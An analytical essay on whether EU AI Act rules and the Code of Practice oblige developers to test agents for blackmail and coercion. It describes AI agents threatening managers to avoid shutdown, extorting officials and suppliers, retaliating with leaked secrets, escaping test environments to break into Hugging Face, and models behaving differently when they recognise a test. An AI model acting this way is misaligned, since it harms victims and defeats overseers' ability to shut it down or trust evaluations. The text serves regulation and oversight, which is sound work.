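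ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. In the most striking incident, two OpenAI models under test launched more than 700 agents, which together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission asked how many such incidents there had been, which models were responsible and which had occurred in Europe. It was still analysing the answers to the August requests. Virkkunen said that the Commission could also open investigations, but that information requests always come first.

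These published accounts don't mention any question about threats or blackmail. The Commission did ask how companies had used outside experts to test their models, and Virkkunen described such testing as an obligation under the Act. That description goes further than Article 55(1)(a), which does not specify who must carry out the evaluation. The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice.

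Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Incident reports would probably work even less well for blackmail, because an executive whom an agent has threatened over an affair may prefer to tell nobody, while a company whose servers have been attacked has good reason to complain.

An employee could also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report blackmail test results that a developer had withheld. A company that builds products on someone else's model can lodge a complaint against the model's provider. For instance, if an accounting firm's software supplier found that its assistant had threatened a client, the supplier could ask the AI Office to look into the underlying model.

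### Whether the AI Office could run a coercion test now

The AI Office could use Article 91 to obtain the results of tests that a developer has already run. For example, it could ask for the blackmail results that Anthropic left out of the Haiku 4.5 system card. It probably could not use Article 91 to make a developer run a new test, because a developer with no results can truthfully say so. But that answer would help the AI Office justify running the test itself.

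The European Commission's *Article 92*, a consolidated text of the provision, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may check whether a provider is complying with the Act, if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or it may investigate systemic risks at Union level. Neither ground requires it to prove first that coercion is a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation but is not required. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and its request for access must give reasons and a deadline. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

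The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out the detailed rules. It allows the Commission to request any access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, even more than the provider's own employees have. This can include the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The provider must also make sure that technical limits do not seriously hinder the evaluation.

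Two of these rules would be especially useful for a coercion test. The Commission can require the provider to stop logging the Commission's access to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This would make it harder for the developer to learn the scenario and train the next model to pass it. Evaluators can also ask to inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with the model, which outsiders who can only send it messages cannot do. With enough access, evaluators could suppress the model's recognition that it is in a test, as researchers have done in blackmail experiments.

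The AI Office could run a coercion test under existing rules. If it asked a provider what tests it had done and found the answer inadequate, it could obtain access to the model and run a simulation in which the model manages a fictional company's email and is due to be shut down within days. A provider that refused access would risk a fine.

This would still be a regulator's test of one model, which other developers would not have to repeat. The test might also come late, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the rules can still apply to a model used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights. An unreleased agent that a developer used to manage its own staff might therefore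 be covered.

If the model failed the test, the question of whether the risk is systemic would arise again. To require mitigation under Article 93, the Commission would need a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level, and a low blackmail rate in an artificial scenario might not justify one. The Commission would have a stronger case if the threats persisted across several realistic scenarios and the provider had never looked for them.

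The Commission's limited capacity is the more immediate obstacle. In May 2026 it still depended on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to one of its models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had produced no agreement. The Commission can now demand access, and by September it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also sought contractors to help evaluate agents.

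Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The AI Office may reasonably deal with blackmail later, because it has so few people and AI agents are breaking into other companies' servers.

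### Companies that have not signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant to coercion. Meta has not signed the code.

Article 55 applies equally to Anthropic, which signed the Code, and Meta, which did not. A company that has not signed must show that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. Meta can therefore organise its risk assessment differently and choose its own tests, but it cannot leave out a systemic risk named in the Code on the grounds that it did not sign.

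A signatory that follows the Code is in a good position to defend itself, but the AI Office can still find that it has neglected a risk. The Omnibus states in a recital that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity. CSET's account, in which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, therefore overstates the protection that signing gives. The Omnibus also amended Article 56(6), so that the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate and can no longer approve it through a formal implementing act.

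In practice the Code also affects companies that reject it. Mätzler, a lawyer, infers from the questions in the August requests that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way, though the Act only requires adequate means of compliance. If signatories have to test their agents for threats, Meta, which rejected the Code, will need either a similar test or a good explanation of how it otherwise assesses that risk.

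## The Code's loss-of-control category

Whether Signatories must test their agents for threat-making depends on which risks the Code requires them to assess. Every Signatory must assess four risks, regardless of its model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A Signatory therefore cannot deny that loss of control is a systemic risk, but it can still argue that blackmail isn't a form of it.

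### What the clause covers

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has put online, addresses loss of control in Appendix 1.4(2). The clause concerns humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible sources includes misalignment with human intent, deception, "resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking behaviour".

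Shutdown blackmail fits this wording well. An agent that threatens to reveal a manager's job application unless she cancels Friday's shutdown is trying to take away her ability to shut it down. If she gives in, she still has the technical means to shut it down but is afraid to use them, so her ability to do so is hardly reliable. The clause covers risks, so the threat matters even if she ignores it.

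Testers can observe resistance to goal modification in a single office. A developer could object that the office manager controls only her own company's use of the model, which keeps running for thousands of other customers, and that humans lose the ability to shut down "a model" only when the developer itself can no longer withdraw it. But an assessment limited to that final stage would leave testers almost nothing to observe. An agent that blackmails an office manager also gives its developer good reason to ask what it would do to the engineers who retire old models.

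Extortion for gain fits this category badly. When the restaurant chain's buying agent threatens a supplier with photographs of rats, the chain can still change the agent's instructions or switch it off. Even if the chain had forbidden threats, it makes more sense to count disobedience as a failure to "reliably direct" the agent only when the agent persists after someone tries to correct it, or hides what it is doing. Otherwise, an agent that ignored a request for shorter emails would also be out of control. If the chain ordered the extortion, it has not lost control of the agent.

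Retaliation usually falls outside the clause too. If an agent loses a refund dispute with a customer and then sends his private messages to his employer, the agent is no harder to shut down than before. The clause becomes more relevant if the victim is the person who decided to replace the agent. Suppose the manager has scheduled a shutdown that nobody can cancel, and the agent publishes her job application in its last hour. The shutdown goes ahead, but other managers who hear what happened may hesitate to retire their own agents. Repeated retaliation could therefore weaken human control even if no agent makes a demand.

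Threats between AI systems fit this category worst, because the clause protects human control. Alice and Bob can each switch off their own agent, whatever the two agents threaten to do to each other's shops. The exception is a threat against an AI system that supervises on a human's behalf. If a company relies on one model to approve another model's code, the coding model undermines the company's control when it threatens its reviewer.

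### Shutdown blackmail in the Code's procedure

The Code sets out a procedure for assessing each risk. Suppose a Signatory called Larkfield is about to sell a model that runs office email. Larkfield and its figures are invented, but the steps come from the Code.

Larkfield first has to write risk scenarios. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios but lets the company decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. In one of Larkfield's scenarios, an email agent learns that a manager will replace it and finds something damaging about her in the inbox. A company could easily leave out blackmail at this step. If Larkfield had written only about a model that copies itself to outside servers, it would have tested for that and might never have looked for threats.

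Measure 3.1 makes such an omission harder to defend. It requires signatories to gather outside information relevant to the risk, for example through literature reviews and incident databases, and Measure 3.2 requires them to use this information when designing their tests. Anyone who reviews the research on models that resist shutdown will soon find the blackmail experiments.

Appendix 3 sets the standard for the tests. Larkfield must give the model the tools it would have in a real office. The testers need adequate access to the model, which can include its written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The results must have "external validity", meaning they are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. If the model had recognised the best-known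 blackmail scenario, a score of zero on it would not meet that standard.

Larkfield therefore builds six new fictional offices and runs the agent 500 times in each. The agent blackmails someone in 6 of the 3,000 runs, or 0.2%. The testers then repeat the experiment while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, and the agent blackmails someone in 45 runs, or 1.5%.

Measures 3.3 and 3.4 require the company to work out how the behaviour could lead to harm, and to estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. Larkfield expects 400,000 offices to use the agent. It assumes that each year, in 1% of them, the agent will learn that it is being replaced and will have damaging information about the person responsible. That makes 4,000 occasions a year, and between 8 and 60 threats. If one recipient in four gives in, between 2 and 15 managers a year will keep running an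 agent they wanted to switch off.

The 1% is the least certain figure, and Larkfield cannot get it from a laboratory experiment. Larkfield might learn more after release, when Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model. The Code also accepts estimates in words, so Larkfield could leave out the arithmetic and rate the risk "moderate".

Under Measure 4.1, Larkfield must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. It has to allow a safety margin in case its tests understated the danger, so it relies on the 1.5% figure and decides the risk is too high. Under Measure 4.2, it cannot go ahead until it has dealt with the problem and assessed the risk again. Larkfield retrains the model and adds a filter that holds back threatening emails. In the second round, with test recognition still suppressed, 3 threats get through in 3,000 runs. That implies about four threats a year, one of them successful,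 and Larkfield accepts the risk.

Larkfield must explain this decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires all relevant test results, an account of how Larkfield ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. Five random transcripts would probably contain no blackmail, since the chance that at least one does is about 1% at a blackmail rate of 0.2% and about 7% at a rate of 1.5%. However, Larkfield must also include any transcripts that materially help to explain the risk, and the blackmail emails clearly do. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample.

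The report must describe the limits of Larkfield's safeguards. One limit the Code mentions is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make future instances harder to detect. The AI Office normally receives the full report by the day of release, while the public gets a summary at most. The Office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company supplies an interim version.

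### Wording that could let a developer avoid the test

A Signatory less careful than Larkfield could use several passages to avoid testing whether its model makes threats. The first is in Measure 3.2, under which evaluations assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". (Affordances are what the model's situation lets it do, such as send email.) Because of the "or", a developer could claim to comply by testing capabilities alone. It might show that its model cannot yet run for a week without supervision, but never test whether the model blackmails people within the first few hours.

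This reading is weak when the risk is that a model will blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The same measure requires methods that suit the risk, and a capability test reveals very little here because almost any capable model can write a threat. Signatories must also run open-ended tests to look for unexpected behaviour. Measure 7.1 requires them to describe the model's propensities in the Model Report, which would be hard for a developer that had never measured them.

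The rule on risk tiers is a bigger problem because it pushes companies to focus on capability when they assess loss of control, the risk for which propensity matters most. A tier is a level of risk that a company defines in advance and uses to decide whether a model is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires Signatories to define tiers by capability, and they "may additionally" take propensities into account. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk that the Code doesn't name, a company can use other criteria, but it has to use tiers for loss of control.

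The Code doesn't prescribe what the tiers should be, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Larkfield could define its next tier as the ability to work unsupervised for a month. A model that could work unsupervised for only a day would fall below that tier, even if it blackmailed someone in most of its tests.

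There are reasons to emphasise capability. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting wrote that the core of the Act's definition is risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. Capabilities are also easier to measure than propensities, which can appear to vanish when a model recognises a test. And the acceptance decision must take into account everything learned in the analysis, so a company could not ignore a high blackmail rate it had found, though it would have no such result to consider if it never ran the test.

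Under a further exemption in Appendix 2, a Signatory need not bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model, or give them free access afterwards. It must still run its own evaluations. To qualify, the new model must present no materially different risk scenario and score no higher than the reference model on quick capability benchmarks, apart from minor differences. The Signatory must also know of no difference in propensities likely to make the risk materially worse.

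The word "known" favors developers that do not test, because a developer that has not measured threats in either model knows of no difference between them. The appendix tells Signatories to allow a wide safety margin for missing information, but it requires benchmark scores only for capabilities.

A reference model need not have gone through the Code's procedure if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Claude Opus 4, released that May, meets this condition. The AI Office could reply that a model cannot serve as a reference if there are other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and that Opus 4's blackmail results are such grounds. The benchmark condition also rules out comparing a much more capable new model with Opus 4. The exemption is likely to matter more for cheaper models and minor updates, which a developer can compare with its latest flagship.

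### How the AI Office should read the Code

One of the Code's recitals calls for "purposive interpretation" of ambiguous wording, which means reading each commitment in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Another states that Signatories will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what most companies accept as best practice.

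The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of another part of the Code, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It considers the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, along with the principle of *effet utile*, under which lawyers prefer a reading that gives a provision practical effect. If Measure 3.2 is read the same way, it is hard to accept a loss-of-control assessment that never checks whether the model resists shutdown.

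The same analysis considers proportionality, which a developer could invoke against an expensive test. Cost is a weak reason to skip blackmail tests altogether, since the 2025 study ran each model only 100 times, but it is a better reason not to require tests of every form of resistance. The developer might test whether its agent disables a shutdown program and claim that this is enough.

A strong reply is that the two tests measure different things. An agent trained to respect technical controls may refuse to tamper with the shutdown program but still pressure the person who operates those controls. The Code is therefore best read as requiring Signatories to test for shutdown blackmail in any model they expect people to use as an agent with access to private messages. But this depends on which scenarios count as appropriate, and the Signatory is the first to decide that.

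Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and in her view nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

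Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and to give the AI Office that information on request. The AI Office could therefore ask Larkfield why it had written no blackmail scenario, and Larkfield would have to answer. But this depends on the AI Office thinking to ask, and the answer may never be made public.

### What the companies' own frameworks say

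The Code also requires each Signatory to write a framework describing how it manages systemic risk. OpenAI (2026) published its latest, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to cover both the Code and California's law on advanced AI. The framework defines loss of control more broadly than the Code does, including autonomous conduct that would be extortion, theft, assault or murder if a human did it. This wording closely follows the Californian law. Read on its own, the definition could cover both the buying agent that extorts a discount and the email agent that resists shutdown.

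The rest of the framework gives extortion much less weight. OpenAI counts only severe harm as systemic risk, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its loss-of-control tiers depend on how well a model can work alone, deceive people and evade monitoring. In the middle tier, for example, a model roughly matches a human expert on long projects and can reliably escape detection. None of the tiers depends on how often a model makes threats, and the framework names no test for blackmail or coercion. OpenAI describes the tiers as "exploratory" except where they concern AI that improves itself.

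OpenAI's text is also narrower than the Code on Model Report updates and independent evaluation. Under the Code, a Signatory can skip the six-monthly update of a Model Report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities, so a model that became more likely to threaten people without becoming more capable might not get an updated report. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" seek help from independent evaluators, whereas the Code requires them unless an exemption applies. The published document is a summary, and the full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office could be stricter.

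Google relies even more explicitly on capability. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the risk from a model is acceptable if the model reaches none of the defined capability levels, because it should be unable to contribute substantially to serious harm. Google considers propensities when it first identifies risks, but it weighs them in deciding whether a risk is acceptable only after a model has reached a relevant level. A cheap model that readily blackmails people, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the 2025 study, could therefore be judged acceptable because it falls below every level.

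Once a model reaches the level for misalignment, Google can still accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would cause significant harm. A good blackmail test could support or undermine that judgement, but the acceptance rules don't require one. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the version of the framework published in April merged misalignment with the risks of automated AI research. The article describes the framework as improved but still dependent on the company's internal judgement. Google's approach to misalignment is recent, and in November 2025 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still called it "exploratory".

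Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announces a framework that covers sabotage by AI and loss of control. The announcement describes a tiered system for evaluating capabilities and doesn't mention blackmail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives more weight to propensity, basing its analysis of sabotage partly on an assessment of the models' alignment, including pre-release findings.

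Anthropic has also published blackmail results for its own models since May 2025, before the Code existed. Those results may put pressure on its competitors. A Signatory has to use methods at the forefront of research, and will find it hard to explain why its loss-of-control tests omit something a rival has measured for more than a year.

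## The Code's harmful-manipulation category

The loss-of-control clause covers an agent that blackmails a manager to stay switched on, but it does little for people an agent threatens for other reasons. Of the other three risks that every Signatory must assess, harmful manipulation is the most likely to cover those threats. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues define it in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* as risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" and work "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", a list that does not include coercion.

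### Whether a threat fits the wording

Suppose a property company tells its AI agent to get a housing scheme approved. The agent learns from the company's files that the chair of the city's planning committee has secretly attended a clinic for alcoholism. It writes to her, offering to keep quiet if she votes for the scheme.

This is hardly loss of control, but it fits the words "strategic distortion of human behaviour" well. The agent chose its method to reach a goal, and if it succeeds, it will change how the chair votes. Her opinion of the scheme may not change, but it need not, because the clause covers behaviour "or" beliefs.

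The main difficulty is the list of means, which on a narrow reading is complete and excludes threats. The manipulation clause names three means without a "such as", whereas the loss-of-control clause says that its risks "may emerge from" various sources, which leaves room for others. The manipulation clause also stresses influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect, and a threat works only if the victim notices it. Researchers often distinguish coercion from manipulation too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats coercion as related to manipulation but distinct from it, because coercion forcibly restricts a person's options.

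On a broad reading, the blackmail message is personalised targeting, because it relies on private facts about one woman and would be useless against anyone else. The clause introduces hidden influence with the word "particularly", so it doesn't exclude influence that the victim can see. Some threats also involve deception, for example if the agent falsely claims to have the clinic's records.

The broad reading is better, at least for people in the chair's position, though the narrow one is not absurd. "Personalised targeting" usually means choosing a message to suit its recipient, as when a campaign sends different advertisements to anxious and to angry voters, whereas in blackmail the private facts are what the agent threatens to reveal. But under one of the Code's recitals, Signatories should resolve doubts about this appendix in good faith, considering how probable and severe the harm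 is. It would be strange if a developer had to assess whether its agent could flatter the chair into changing her vote, but could ignore whether it would blackmail her.

The condition about targets excludes more cases. Ministers and judges are surely high-stakes decision-makers, and the planning chair probably is. An office manager who decides to replace an email agent and the supplier with rats in its warehouse are not. Extortion of ordinary people could still qualify if it were common enough to target a large population. The victims wouldn't all need to receive the same message, since personalised targeting implies different messages for different people.

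Pure retaliation falls outside the clause. An agent that loses a refund dispute and sends the customer's private messages to his employer isn't trying to change what anyone does. The attack on Scott Shambaugh is a closer case, because it seemed intended to make him accept the agent's code, but it is debatable whether a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library makes high-stakes decisions. The clause also requires that the behaviour be human, so it doesn't cover threats between AI systems unless the threatened system passes the threat on to a person who meets the condition about targets.

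### Whether "enabling" covers a model that acts unprompted

The word "enabling" suggests that the model helps someone else. The clauses on weapons and cyber offence also use it, and both mention making attacks easier for "malicious actors". If the word means the same in the manipulation clause, a Signatory must find out whether a criminal could use its model to blackmail the planning chair, but need not find out whether the model would blackmail her when its owner had asked it only to get planning permission.

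However, the manipulation clause can reasonably cover unintentional risks, including misalignment, as well as intentional ones. It doesn't mention malicious actors, but it does mention multi-turn interactions, in which the model itself may be talking to the victim. The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk also includes a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, with manipulation and deception as the examples. Such a tendency would matter much less if the Code were concerned only with models that follow a criminal's instructions. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) noted that measures might need to distinguish intentional risks from unintentional ones, including misalignment, so the drafters had both in mind.

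In practice, developers and testers concentrate on misuse. Google DeepMind's safety framework treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, in which people exploit a model's capabilities to cause harm. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which gathers evidence on the Code's four named risks, includes harmful requests about manipulation in its tests. Such requests can show whether a model refuses to help a blackmailer, but not whether it would blackmail anyone unprompted.

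### What the earlier drafts show

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, listed "persuasion and manipulation" as a systemic risk and gave election interference as an example, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) changed this to "large-scale, harmful manipulation". Its examples were large-scale election interference and coordinated campaigns that distort public discourse, knowledge and behaviour. The definition did not mention coercion or threats, and the drafters did not say why when they explained their changes.

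Tech Policy Press reported that in the third draft, published in March 2025, harmful manipulation was one of only four risks that companies had to assess. The final wording added the phrase "high-stakes decision-makers", which was missing from the second draft's definition. Without that phrase, the category would be about mass campaigns, and blackmail of a single official would hardly fit.

The second draft also explained that the drafters chose which risks to name by considering whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model's provider could assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least parts of it could be assessed. Coercion would have been weak on the last criterion in December 2024, because Anthropic did not publish its shutdown-blackmail test until the following May. This may explain why the drafts don't mention threats, though the drafters may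 just not have thought of them. Either way, there is no sign that they considered coercion and rejected it, so its absence is weak evidence for the narrow reading.

The examples in the drafts are better evidence for that reading, because they all concern politics and public opinion. Others have understood the final text similarly. A team of experts interpreted the Code's risks for *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which examines whether existing benchmarks can show compliance with the EU's rules. They took harmful manipulation to mean large-scale deception, political interference and social destabilisation.

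The drafting negotiations point slightly the other way. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), negotiators disagreed about whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal attention to other risks, such as harm to fundamental rights. The paper describes the result as a compromise and notes that the list of named risks hardly refers to fundamental rights except in the manipulation clause. Blackmail attacks a person's private life, so it fits naturally under this clause. But the clause's wording is disputed even for elections, the example the drafting started with. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* calls it too vague to capture the risks to democracy.

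### The ban on manipulative systems, and consumer law

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies to systems rather than models and doesn't require testing, but it helps show what EU legislators mean by manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes the European Parliament's version of June 2023, which required the technique to impair a person's "ability to make an informed decision". The final Act kept that condition.

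Blackmail doesn't fit this condition well. If the agent's threat is clear and truthful, the planning chair is well informed about what the agent has found, what it demands and what it will do if she refuses. But the threat takes away her freedom to vote as she thinks right.

Official guidance on the ban is broader in places. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those used to influence, change or control people's behaviour, and a threat does all three. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 use similar wording but add that the technique must undermine people's autonomy and free choice, which blackmail clearly does. But guidance on what counts as a technique cannot remove the separate condition about informed decisions. The ban is more helpful on unprompted behaviour, because Recital 29, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu,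 refers to systems with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so nobody need have intended the distortion.

EU consumer law deals with coercion explicitly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 separates misleading practices, which give consumers false or incomplete information, from aggressive ones, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair their freedom of choice. Threatening language is one sign of an aggressive practice. If a gym's billing agent threatened to tell a customer's neighbours about her debts, the directive could apply even if the information about the debts were true. But it covers only businesses' dealings with consumers, so it wouldn't protect the planning chair, the office manager or the supplier.

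A developer could argue from the directive that EU law names coercion where it regulates it, so the Code's omission of the word is deliberate. That argument is weaker because independent experts, not legislators, wrote the Code. The directive also treats coercion as a way of making people take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, which is close to what the Code calls distorting behaviour. Unlike Article 5, the manipulation clause has no condition about informed decisions. The comparison with consumer law gives the broad reading some support, while the comparison with Article 5 mostly favours the narrow one.

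### How developers test for manipulation

Google DeepMind has published unusually detailed manipulation tests. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. The company argues against very costly security measures partly because manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly and society could defend itself. That may be true of propaganda, but it is less convincing for a blackmail email that gives the victim only a few hours to respond.

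Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five rounds, while a control group read cards that favoured one side. Everyone then gave their opinion again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, for example, participants could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group that the researchers had invented.

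The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against a policy. In one version they explicitly told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic in the first version, compared with 8.8% in the second. The second figure is closer to a measure of the model's propensity to manipulate, although the model was still pursuing a goal the researchers had given it.

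Manipulating more often did not reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. The model had the most influence on investment decisions and the least on health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that testers should measure separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds. Tests for threats should also separate the two, because a blackmail attempt can harm someone who never gives in.

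The researchers used another language model to look for eight tactics in the replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Threats are not on the list. Appeals to fear come closest, and *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary of the research, gives the example of an AI that uses fear to pressure someone into a bad decision about their health. But warning that a policy will put people out of work is different from threatening to get someone sacked. A scoring model might label a blackmail message as an appeal to fear, but the results would then show slightly more fear-mongering and not that the tested model had blackmailed anyone.

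These studies would not test coercion even if threats were added to the list. The model was chatting with strangers about topics such as rail investment and sleep supplements. It had no access to their secrets and no obvious way to punish them for disagreeing, so we could infer very little from a score of zero for threats about an agent that runs an office. In the policy studies, appeals to fear were associated with less success in changing minds, but that is no reason to expect threats to fail. The planning chair could lose her reputation by ignoring a threat, whereas participants lost nothing by ignoring the model.

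Ethics also limits these tests. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers cannot defensibly cause participants real harm, and blackmailing people with their own secrets would harm them. A coercion test therefore has to use fictional victims, as the 2025 blackmail study did, so it can measure how often a model makes threats but not how often real people would give in. King says that Google DeepMind plans to study how agents' abilities contribute to manipulation, which would bring its tests closer to the situations in which threats are possible.

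### How a coercion scenario could enter the Code's tests

The Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office and the Code's Signatories discuss how to apply the Code, took up harmful manipulation on 27 March 2026. The AI Office took the view that evaluations should reflect concrete risk scenarios. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants discussed how to define realistic scenarios, such as those involving chatbots, applications or widely distributed AI-generated content. Developers would then use the scenarios to design their tests.

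Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, proposed sorting the scenarios by the context in which people are exposed to the model, including through agents. This matters for coercion because someone whom an agent threatens may never have chosen to use AI. The planning chair received an email from a system working for somebody else, so a test limited to conversations with users would miss her case.

A Signatory could easily write a scenario about threats under Transluce's scheme, though CADE's account of the meeting doesn't mention them. The agent would be told to get a planning application approved, and would have an email account and a folder in which the chair's clinic records sit among ordinary papers. It would also have legitimate ways to pursue approval, such as revising the plans or answering objections. The testers would count both open and veiled threats. They would then repeat the test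 with an owner who asks the agent to put pressure on the chair, to see whether it complies. Together, the two versions would cover both meanings of "enabling".

The scenario would also fit the Code's existing rules on testing, which require evaluators to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. It is harder to establish how often an agent would have access to an official's secrets. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the Taskforce's next meeting, in July, the AI Office discussed using information about models' real-world behavior to support risk assessments. Such information could show how often agents handle sensitive material about people whose decisions they are trying to influence. But a developer that had never considered that its model might make threats would have little reason to look for this information.

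## The Code's duty to look for risks it does not name

An agent that sends a customer's private messages to his employer in revenge usually falls outside both the loss-of-control clause and the harmful-manipulation clause, and so do most threats between AI systems. A Signatory may still have to test for such behavior, because Measure 2.1(1) of the Code requires it to identify other systemic risks its model could pose, in addition to the four the Code names. Any risk it identifies then goes through the same procedure as the named ones.

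The Commission doesn't seem to regard the four named risks as a complete list either. Help Net Security reported that the Commission also expects providers of the most advanced models to address threats to fundamental rights.

### How a Signatory compiles its own list

A Signatory first lists risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic. It then analyses their nature and sources and decides which are systemic.

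Suppose Larkfield, an invented company that sells a model for running office email, is compiling its list of risks. It starts from the five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Almost any harm fits under one of these, so the appendix's examples are more useful. Samwald and colleagues wrote that Signatories "will draw upon" these examples, which makes them hard to ignore. They include privacy, economic security, public mental health and illegal content. An agent that leaks a customer's messages clearly threatens privacy. Extorted discounts could threaten economic security if they were common enough, and a blackmail email is arguably illegal content.

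The examples also include "non-human welfare", which the Code doesn't define but most naturally means the welfare of animals. Threats between AI systems could affect animals. Suppose a feed supplier's agent tells a poultry farm's agent that it will hold back a delivery the farm has already paid for unless the farm accepts a higher price for the next one. If neither agent gives way, the hens go hungry. Some people might want to extend the phrase to AI systems, in case they can suffer. Larkfield wouldn't have to settle that question, because threats between AI systems can harm people and animals anyway.

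In making its list, Larkfield must take account of outside research and of what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If a filter stopped Larkfield's agent just before it sent a client's private messages to his employer, that would probably be a near miss. A similar model can be a competitor's, so the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer who rejected an agent's code, could be relevant if the model behind it resembled Larkfield's.

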